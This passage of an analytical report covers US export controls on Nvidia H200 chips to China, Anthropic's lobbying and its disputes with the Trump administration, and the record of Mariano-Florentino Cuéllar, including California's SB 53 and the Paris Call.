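- An independent laboratory must test samples of each shipment in the United States before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

Existing bans on military use still applied. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese cloud company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

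The testing requirement helped the government collect its share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export control law forbids charging for a licence application, so a direct 25 percent fee would have been easy to challenge. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Sending them through the United States for testing let the government charge a tariff when they arrived, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes. The arrangement was unusual enough that the Congressional Research Service examined its legal basis in March in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

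The AI policy think tank IAPS estimated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that the volume cap would allow about 890,000 chips. It concluded that nobody could realistically control who used them, so sales would also help the Chinese military. In *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, The Information cited three people who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve sales faster.

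Sales were modest. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government's share was about $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

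A day earlier the administration had published its strictest chip rule so far, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of buying them. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which 758 H200s would exceed. Data centres already providing that much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

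Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule restricts chips for data centres serving Chinese customers, but officials can approve applications, and the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. Technopolis News overstated the restriction when it reported that the rule bars chips from these data centres.

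### Anthropic's case for stricter controls

Anthropic argues that chips are China's main constraint. China has plenty of AI researchers and can build power stations quickly, but it can't make enough advanced processors. Amodei made this case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just released a model that rivalled American ones at an apparently low cost, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that costs were falling for everyone and that developers spend the savings on training better models, so the number of chips still matters. He expected the best models of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips.

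Two months later Anthropic asked the administration to close the H20 "loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). It also wanted foreign governments to sign agreements against smuggling before their countries could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published on 30 April, supported the Diffusion Rule, a system of worldwide chip controls that the Biden administration had issued in its last week. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

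Anthropic kept pressing for export controls after losing that argument. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised much of the White House's July 2025 strategy but called strict controls a crucial next step. In December, Chhabra (2025), one of the former Biden officials whose hiring had annoyed the White House, told a Senate committee that Chinese labs were copying American models to make up for their "deficit in compute".

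Amodei was blunter in Davos on 20 January 2026, five days after the H200 rule took effect. He compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and boasting that Boeing had made the casings, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026*. He repeated the comparison that month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The comparison is overblown, since companies also use H200s for advertising and customer service. But the Boeing joke is a fair criticism of the administration's reasoning, because a product that is dangerous in a rival's hands does not become safe when an American company makes it.

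Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting these exports, because Chinese developers compete with it and every chip that goes to China is one fewer for American buyers. But Amodei was also attacking an investor. Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and a company concerned only with money would probably have criticized Nvidia less harshly.

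### The case for selling

The administration mainly argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Developers write software for the chips they have, and Nvidia's customers get used to its programming tools. If Washington cuts them off, they will move to Huawei, China's leading chip designer, which can use the revenue to improve its products and compete with Nvidia in other countries. David Sacks used this argument to defend the H20 reversal. Kessler argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Trump stressed jobs and money for taxpayers.

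Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and blamed them for cutting the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to about 50 percent. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up that market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

Nvidia had responded to Anthropic itself a year earlier. Anthropic's April 2025 post described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packing them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and said American firms should concentrate on innovation. Sacks was also sceptical about smuggling. He pointed out that AI chips come in server racks weighing about two tons, so an inspector could visit a data centre and count them.

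### What the evidence supports

China's behaviour is the biggest problem for the dependence argument, because a seller can't make a customer dependent if the customer's government limits purchases to prevent that. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says Beijing refused most H200 deliveries because it wanted demand for its own chips. By the time the January rule came out, Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

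The financial argument is also weaker than it sounds. TechInsights noted that Chinese buyers compete with existing customers for a limited supply of chips, so a sale to China may only replace one elsewhere. When Nvidia stopped the licensed shipments, Kress said overall revenue would not suffer because the company had a backlog of orders for newer chips. But the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule might cost Nvidia much more, between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year.

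Both sides can cite Huawei's chips as evidence. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives Huawei's 910C a TPP of 12,032, about three quarters of the H200's, and reports that several Chinese chips beat the H20. This supports Huang's view that China can replace what America won't sell. But Huawei can't make nearly enough chips, and for China's AI industry as a whole, that shortage matters more than the quality of any one chip. Anthropic's 2026 policy paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

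Chinese labs have nevertheless stayed close to the best American models, which seems to count against the theory that a lack of chips holds them back. Anthropic attributes their progress to distillation and to evasion of the controls through smuggling and rented foreign data centres. There is good evidence for both, but this explanation makes the theory hard to test, because Anthropic can attribute any Chinese success to evasion and any failure to the controls.

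Anthropic was right about smuggling, and Nvidia was wrong to dismiss it. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export. A year later, on 3 December 2026, Huang admitted the problem under oath to the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

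The senators were most interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He testified that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed servers during a site visit, which is evidence against Sacks's claim that racks are easy to count.

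Huang limited his admission, maintaining that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them and blaming a complicated supply chain. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having lied about diversion, he said he had believed his earlier statements. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing, and Beijing has called the espionage allegations baseless. House members had questioned Huang in private two days before the hearing and counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Lawyers often advise witnesses to answer this way, so the count is poor evidence of what he knew.

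Huang also confirmed at the hearing that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, a donation made a couple of months before the administration allowed the H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The timing is suspicious but does not prove that Nvidia received the approval in exchange for the donation, and Trump had supported selling weaker chips months earlier.

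Rented computing may matter as much as smuggling. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and quoted an export lawyer who thought this may have happened in data centres outside China. It is uncertain whether such training broke the law before November, and Morrison Foerster called the government's claims about earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable". Chinese developers went to considerable trouble to use American chips, which suggests that Chinese chips were not good or plentiful enough.

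### What connects chips to the actions against Anthropic

BIS handled both export disputes. It wrote the H200 rule and enforced the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Kessler defended both policies. BIS used the same kind of private letter to stop H20 sales in April 2025 and to restrict Anthropic's models fourteen months later. Sacks also took part in both disputes, and between them he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture."

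In June 2026 Nvidia could apply to sell H200s to China and expect serious consideration, while Anthropic had to cut off customers in Canada. The two policies seem inconsistent, but officials could answer that a hacking tool is dangerous immediately, while a chip is dangerous only after someone trains a model on it. Anthropic's position has a similar tension. It supported the Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of some advanced AI models as well as chips, so it had already accepted that export law could apply to products like its own. However, a control on weights is much narrower than the June order's control on access.

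Chip exports also contributed to the bad feeling between Anthropic and the administration in 2025. Buchanan, an adviser to Anthropic, reportedly opposed the administration's Gulf chip deal, and Amodei criticised chip sales to China in his reply to Sacks.

It is a much bigger step to claim that the government blacklisted Anthropic or restricted its models because of its chip lobbying. The contract talks had begun the previous autumn, and Hegseth had issued his "any lawful use" policy eleven days before Davos, so the fact that his ultimatum came five weeks after Amodei's remarks there is only weak evidence of a connection. Officials also gave other reasons for the blacklisting and the model restrictions. Resentment over chips may have made some officials less willing to compromise, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

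The chip dispute's link to Cuéllar's appointment is weaker still. Anthropic's announcement of the appointment didn't mention chips, though he took over the company's chip lobbying as part of his job as head of policy. Three months later the administration restricted the foreign data centres that Anthropic had complained about, but there is no sign that he influenced the rule. The Wall Street Journal called it "long-awaited" and tied it to the Huang scandal, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic had asked the government to keep and strengthen.

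## What Cuéllar's record shows about AI regulation and diplomacy

Cuéllar is a law professor who has spent about half of the past 25 years away from his university, working in government, on a court and at a think tank. Anthropic hired someone who knows how officials think, including those who want to regulate companies like Anthropic. He had already helped write a report on how officials should regulate such companies.

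### Government, court and think tank

Cuéllar has worked for three presidents, all Democrats: Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Joe Biden. In 2009 and 2010 he was Obama's special assistant for justice and regulatory policy. The job covered criminal justice, immigration, public health and regulatory reform, so the Daily Journal's shorthand for it, "judicial policy", is misleading. He also sat on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of the spy agencies, and on a State Department advisory board on foreign policy. Those two boards gave him his most relevant experience for Anthropic's disputes with the government, which have been about military software and hacking tools.

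Governor Jerry Brown, also a Democrat, appointed Cuéllar, who had never been a judge, to the California Supreme Court, where he served from 2015 to 2021. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the court refused to make the review site Yelp remove posts that a trial judge had found defamatory, because federal law protects websites from liability for what their users write. Cuéllar dissented, so he did not automatically side with technology companies. In 2019 he joined a unanimous ruling against a state law that would have kept Trump off California's primary ballot unless he released his tax returns. A unanimous vote is weak evidence of Cuéllar's politics, but he did rule for the Republicans against a Democratic legislature.

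Cuéllar's wife, Lucy Koh, is a judge on the Ninth Circuit, where the government appealed Lin's March injunction. Federal law bars judges from hearing a case if their spouse is an officer of one of the parties, so Koh would almost certainly have to stay out of any Anthropic appeal. The court has 29 active judges, so her absence would rarely matter.

Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment from late 2021 and wrote about AI there. In a 2023 essay in *Foreign Policy*, he and his colleague Matt Sheehan argued that American success in AI meant more than staying ahead of China. That November he published *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, about a meeting where the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a joint declaration on AI risks. The Trump administration has been much less supportive of such meetings, and refused to sign the closing statement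 of the Paris summit where Vance spoke in February 2025.

At Carnegie he also co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation and American security with Ernest Moniz, Obama's energy secretary, and Meghan O'Sullivan, who had worked in George W. Bush's White House. As Dastin noted, some leaders of the AI industry have looked to nuclear arms control for ideas about managing their own technology. The comparison is limited, because inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but a stolen AI model fits on a few hard drives. The methods of arms control may be more useful to Cuéllar than the analogy, since people in that field have to bargain with governments they distrust and spend much of their time working out how each side can check the other's promises.

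### The California report

Cuéllar's most important work on AI regulation followed Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. He chose Cuéllar to lead the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

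The three published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They took no position on any bill and asked what a legislature should do about a danger that experts still disagree about. For guidance, they looked at earlier industries, including tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had known about the harm their products did long before the public and kept much of what they knew to themselves. They concluded that AI developers also hold most of the information about their products' risks, so governments should first make them share it. They were unsure whether the most extreme warnings about AI were right, but thought the consequences of doing nothing would be severe if they were.

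This reasoning led them to favour disclosure over detailed technical rules. A legislator who doesn't know which safety measures work can still make companies describe the ones they use, and outsiders can then compare those measures. The approach is cautious, but a company can meet the requirement by accurately describing poor precautions.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on the report for SB 53, and Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025. The law took up all four of the report's main subjects, though not to the same extent:

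| Subject | What the report recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers disclose how they obtain data, handle safety and security, test models before release and track their effects afterwards | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments; they need not disclose training data |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators examine models, with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any; researchers get no new protection |
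| Incident reporting | Developers must report serious incidents, and users may | Developers report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for good-faith warnings about risks that may break no law, possibly extending to contractors | Protection for employees whose work concerns the most serious risks, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers; contractors are left out |

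SB 53 kept incident reporting almost intact but weakened outside testing the most. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the final vote. A developer can therefore comply by testing its own models and disclosing that no outside party tested them.

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test follows another of the report's recommendations, to combine computing power with other measures when deciding whom to regulate. The safety framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. California's attorney general can seek up to $1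 million for each violation.

Anthropic had praised the group's draft in March 2025 and endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. The endorsement mattered politically because most of the industry opposed or avoided the bill, but Anthropic gave up little by making it. The company already published a safety framework, and at its August 2025 revenue rate it took in $1 million in less than two hours. Its support is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest, since the law would require other companies to do what Anthropic already did.

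### How the record looks from the White House

Officials who had complained in 2025 about Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration could see Cuéllar as another one, this time in the company's top job dealing with governments. His California report, which had shaped the best-known state AI law, was probably a bigger problem than his party. Sacks had blamed Anthropic for the spread of such laws, and in December 2025, eight months before the appointment, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge them.

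Cuéllar could reply that his group had helped California replace a strict bill with a milder one. That is a good answer to officials who think SB 53 burdens developers, but it doesn't answer those who think states should not regulate AI at all. SB 53 leaves some room for compromise, because the state may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Cuéllar knows the law well and could build on that in talks about a national standard, if the administration wanted one with real duties.

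Cuéllar's work with Republicans counts in his favour. It includes the nuclear task force and bipartisan lunches with Oren Cass, who told Reuters that Cuéllar would be open to the administration's positions. Cuéllar also chaired the Hewlett Foundation, a large liberal grant-maker that has funded Cass's conservative think tank, American Compass. That funding is decent evidence that Cuéllar takes the other side seriously, but it is also another reason to discount Cass's praise.

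Still, the conservatives in this record are mostly policy scholars and veterans of Bush's administration, and Trump's movement has often defined itself against such people. Cuéllar's Stanford Law School faculty profile, *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*, lists a life membership of the Council on Foreign Relations and a seat on the council of the American Law Institute. These connections help him with foreign ministries, many members of Congress and career officials, but would do little to impress Hegseth.

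Cuéllar's security experience is probably more useful in Washington than his friendships. As a former intelligence adviser, he can discuss classified programmes with officials in familiar terms, and by August much of Anthropic's dealings with the government concerned cybersecurity.

Cuéllar makes sense as someone who could defend Anthropic's existing positions on AI regulation with less friction. He would have been a strange hire if the company had wanted to show that it was giving up on regulation. His appointment would suit a company trying to improve relations with the White House, but it would equally suit one that had no particular plan for Trump and wanted an experienced advocate for rules it already supported.

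### From the Trust to management

When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment to the Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, it said that after leaving Carnegie he would return to Stanford that summer to run the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and the Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a graduate programme. By August, Anthropic was listing the Center job among his past positions and did not mention the Knight-Hennessy one.

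Cuéllar's departure from Carnegie therefore only partly explains the timing. He was free to move in July, but he already had somewhere else to go, and at some point in those six months he and Anthropic agreed on a different plan. The government took both actions against the company during those months, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so the timing does not show that the disputes were the reason for the change.

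The move was awkward for the Trust, which is supposed to be independent of management. Trustees cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic, so they do not profit from a rise in the share price. But a trustee who might want a job there still has a reason to avoid annoying the executives who could offer it.

There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with anyone, and he resigned from the Trust before starting work at the company. But Anthropic has not disclosed when it began discussing the job with him, or whether he stepped back from the Trust's decisions during those talks. If the talks began in the spring, he was judging management while negotiating to join it. A waiting period between leaving the Trust and working for the company would remove most of this worry, but Anthropic did not mention one in either of its announcements.

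The hire also had a possible benefit, because Anthropic now has a senior executive who has seen the company from the Trust's side and publicly promised in January to keep its decisions "grounded in the broader public interest". He may bring some of that perspective and commitment into management, though he no longer has a vote on who sits on the board. But the Trust lost a member with rare experience of government during the company's worst conflict with a government, which left it with three members until Stubbs joined in October.

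### India

Cuéllar's best-documented foreign work in his first four months is a three-day visit to India in early December 2026. On 3 December he announced that Anthropic would open a laboratory there in early 2027, according to *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. A small team of local engineers will work with government agencies, research institutes and charities on projects such as making public services easier to access, defending against cyberattacks, and helping farmers, teachers and health workers in their own languages.

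He met S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, took part in a technology discussion at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and was due to speak at the Global Technology Summit in Delhi. Carnegie's Indian centre has long run that summit with the foreign ministry, so he was partly drawing on contacts from his last job.

He also met the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, who wrote on X afterwards that they had discussed technology collaborations and "the importance of trusted partnerships", according to IANS's *Discussed immense potential of technology collaborations* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Jaishankar meets Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar in Delhi; discusses trusted tech partnerships* (2026) connected the meeting with that week's news about AI and encryption, a subject Jaishankar did not mention in his post.

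"Trusted partnerships" is stock diplomatic language, but India had a specific reason to care about trust. Anthropic already works with the national agency that handles digital government services and with CERT-In, the country's cybersecurity response team. In June, an order from Washington had cut every Indian user off from Anthropic's two best models overnight. The same order today would also apply to the Indian engineers in the new laboratory. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which the British think tank Chatham House published two days after Lutnick lifted the restrictions, described the administration's approach as volatile and as undermining global AI governance.

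Cuéllar cannot promise a foreign government that this will not happen again, because Anthropic does not make that decision. His work abroad therefore depends on the company's relationship with Washington. He did not address this in his published remarks in India. He praised the country's public digital systems, which serve more than a billion people, and said Anthropic was "starting small".

Jeffrey Bleich, the former general counsel who became an international envoy, also does diplomatic work for Anthropic. He was a lawyer in Obama's White House and then ambassador to Australia. Anthropic gave two of its most senior diplomatic jobs to former Obama aides in the same year, which suggests that it was not choosing people for their appeal to Trump's staff. How the two divide the foreign work is not public, and neither are any meetings Bleich has held in his new role.

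### The Paris Call

Anthropic's main international commitment since August is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration from a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November 2026. It is not a treaty and carries no penalties. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak.

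The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that others could still join. The Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, without explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft appear on both.

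The declaration also covers the four subjects of the California report. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, which lets a company continue much as before. Companies and governments are to share timely information about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

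The resemblance is weak evidence of Cuéllar's influence. By 2026 these ideas were common in AI policy, and the declaration cites earlier agreements, such as the safety commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic also held similar views before it hired him. It had written in a statement of its policy priorities, available by June, that only governments could make binding rules for the whole industry and negotiate international agreements on AI.

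In one promise that goes beyond SB 53, developers agreed to build mechanisms to shut down models, including during training and internal use, but only for operations "within their control". That qualification meant Anthropic could sign the Paris Call without contradicting what it had told American courts, that it could not switch off a model once the Pentagon had it.

The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Anthropic could have irritated the White House by joining an international effort that its own government had declined to join, but OpenAI and Microsoft also joined, and neither was in a comparable fight with the administration.

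Cuéllar's part in the declaration is unknown. The published versions describe the signatories as heads of state or government and chief executives, so Amodei signed for Anthropic, and Stanciuc lists him among those who joined the talks by video. As head of the company's international work, Cuéllar would normally have prepared its position, but neither version mentions him, and no public account identifies who negotiated the wording for Anthropic.

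## How relations with Washington moved before and after the appointment

By autumn 2026 Anthropic was on better terms with the White House and the Commerce Department than it had been in the spring. Cuéllar had started work in between, but much of the improvement came before 4 August. By then the White House chief of staff had met Amodei, Trump had said he no longer considered the company a threat, and the Commerce Department had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

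### What the comparison can prove

Cuéllar's work as global affairs chief cannot have caused anything that happened before he had the job. He could have contributed to later events, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether he did, because we don't know how the autumn would have gone with the post unfilled.

The comparison also tends to make a new executive look more effective than they are. Relations that are already improving often keep improving for a while, whoever is in charge. Companies tend to look for help with a government after a crisis, when relations have more room to improve than to worsen, so an executive who did nothing could still appear to have succeeded.

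Judging an appointment only by what happened next can be misleading. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Before the month ended, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but the contract dispute behind his order had begun the previous autumn.

Comparing Anthropic with other AI companies is a partial test of whether the appointment improved relations. If the White House became friendlier to the whole industry at the same time, Anthropic's choice of executive is unlikely to be the reason.

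### Early efforts that failed

Anthropic had been trying to improve relations since at least August 2025, when it set up its bipartisan national security advisory council. In his October reply to Sacks, Amodei recalled a "good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. He also said Anthropic's chief product officer had attended a White House event on using AI in healthcare, as 404 Media reported. Amodei held further meetings in December, the month Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

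These efforts did little to change the White House's opinion. Sacks saw Anthropic's hiring of three former Biden officials as a sign that the company would not support his agenda, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*. Amodei also did not attend a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025. He told the Journal that Anthropic's aims had nothing to do with "woke" politics or opposition to it.

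In a memo to employees that he wrote on the day of the February break and that soon leaked, Amodei said the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump" and because the company had not given him "dictator-style praise", as quoted in Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*. Futurism noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political group. Amodei apologised for the memo on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), where he also said Anthropic would sue.

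The memo may have been partly right about why officials found OpenAI easier to like, but it does not explain why Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term. It also gave officials who already disliked Amodei another reason to dislike him.

### The spring contacts over Mythos

The White House reopened contact seven weeks after the break. On 17 April Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, met Amodei to ask about the new Mythos model, according to AP's *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO*. Before the meeting, Fortune (2026) quoted an unnamed official who said that any new technology the government might use would first need a period of technical evaluation. The remark was cautious, but it suggests that the administration had not ruled Anthropic out for good as a supplier.

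Anthropic employees then met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that spring to discuss Mythos and possible presidential action on AI. The company also talked to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security ‘risk’* (Sunil, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that dated the improvement in relations to Amodei's April visit. The talks with Bessent reportedly helped Trump's team write its June executive order. The White House invited Amodei to the signing planned for 21 May, but Trump called it off.

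Most of this came from anonymous sources, who may have wanted the relationship to look healthy shortly before Anthropic sold shares. The invitation is harder to dismiss, because Trump's staff wanted Amodei at a public ceremony in May even though Trump had accused Anthropic in February of trying to strong-arm the military.

Hegseth, by contrast, called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 June he refused to reconsider the Pentagon's label.

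The thaw also did not protect Anthropic from the model export directive on 12 June, three weeks after the planned signing. The directive was the government's harshest measure yet against the company's products. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a year in which signs of better relations had quickly given way to new trouble. A single friendly gesture, before or after August, is therefore a poor predictor of what came next.

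### Trump's statement in June

Trump met Amodei at the G7 summit in June, a few days after the directive. He then told Axios that he no longer viewed Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly". Constantin (2026) reported the interview on 19 June in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* and wrote that Trump had signalled he might ease the restrictions on the two models. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions eleven days later.

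This friendlier stance was the clearest change in the president's position all year, and it came more than six weeks before Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment. That same week, Axios reported that Sacks, Anthropic's most persistent critic in the White House, was stepping back from daily work on AI policy.

Trump's words had less effect at the Pentagon. If he thought Anthropic was harmless, he could have told Hegseth, his defence secretary, to withdraw the finding that it was dangerous. He evidently did not, and government lawyers spent the summer defending that finding in two courts. Trump may have been speaking loosely, or unwilling to overrule Hegseth during a lawsuit.

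### Lutnick's "back on the right side"

The first notable friendly signal after the appointment came from Howard Lutnick, who had signed the June directive. In an interview on 1 September, Mike Allen of Axios asked him if he trusted Amodei. Lutnick first answered about the company, saying "We trust Anthropic" and adding, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He then ended his answer with a yes.

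The Commerce Department had asked Anthropic to deal with the security problems in its models, and the company made its commitments in June. When the models returned, Lutnick gave as his reason that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to Here & Now's *Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are back on the market* (2026). Cuéllar became global affairs chief in August, so he may have helped the company keep those commitments, but he did not negotiate them in that role.

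Curi credited Tom Brown, the co-founder who had led the June talks, with repairing relations, and did not mention Cuéllar. On 2 September Lutnick introduced Brown to ministers from the G20 countries at a meeting in North Carolina. Brown told them he "really" loved a recent post by Trump on the benefits of data centres, and he highlighted Anthropic's support for the administration's "ratepayer pledge".

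An international meeting hosted by the American government would have been a natural place to introduce a new chief global affairs officer. Lutnick understandably chose Brown, whom he already knew, but the choice suggests that Brown was still the company's main contact with the department four weeks after the appointment.

### From "hoax" to dinner

Trump and Amodei disagreed publicly for much of September. Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that without a slowdown, AI might within six to twelve months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also mocked Amodei on Truth Social as a "perfect little angel".

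Trump's allies were meanwhile sending the White House talking points about Amodei's role in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI catastrophes. Curi and Caputo also reported that a scheduling conflict kept Amodei from a state dinner attended by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Trump then personally invited Amodei to a private dinner, according to one of their sources.

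Trump and Amodei dined at the White House on 27 September. *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that this was their first one-on-one meeting. Months earlier, some people had advised against such a meeting because, one senior official told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The invitation was therefore an improvement in Amodei's access to Trump.

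Trump showed no sign of having changed his mind about AI. Hours before his dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, he told reporters he was for "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, *Let's go and let's win*, 2026). He had rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted (CBS News, *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's label two days before the dinner (ABC News, *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*, 2026), and the label stayed in place afterwards.

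### The White House Accord and the Genesis pledge

Two days later, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

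Anthropic had reason to be pleased with the promise of outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. But the companies made that promise voluntarily, and how demanding the audits would be depended on a standard that officials had not yet published.

The Accord is also the best reason to think that something other than Anthropic's diplomacy was improving relations. The same terms cover six companies, including Nvidia, Anthropic's main opponent on chip exports. By late September the White House wanted the whole industry to show publicly that it took safety seriously, and leaving out the developer best known for demanding this would have looked odd.

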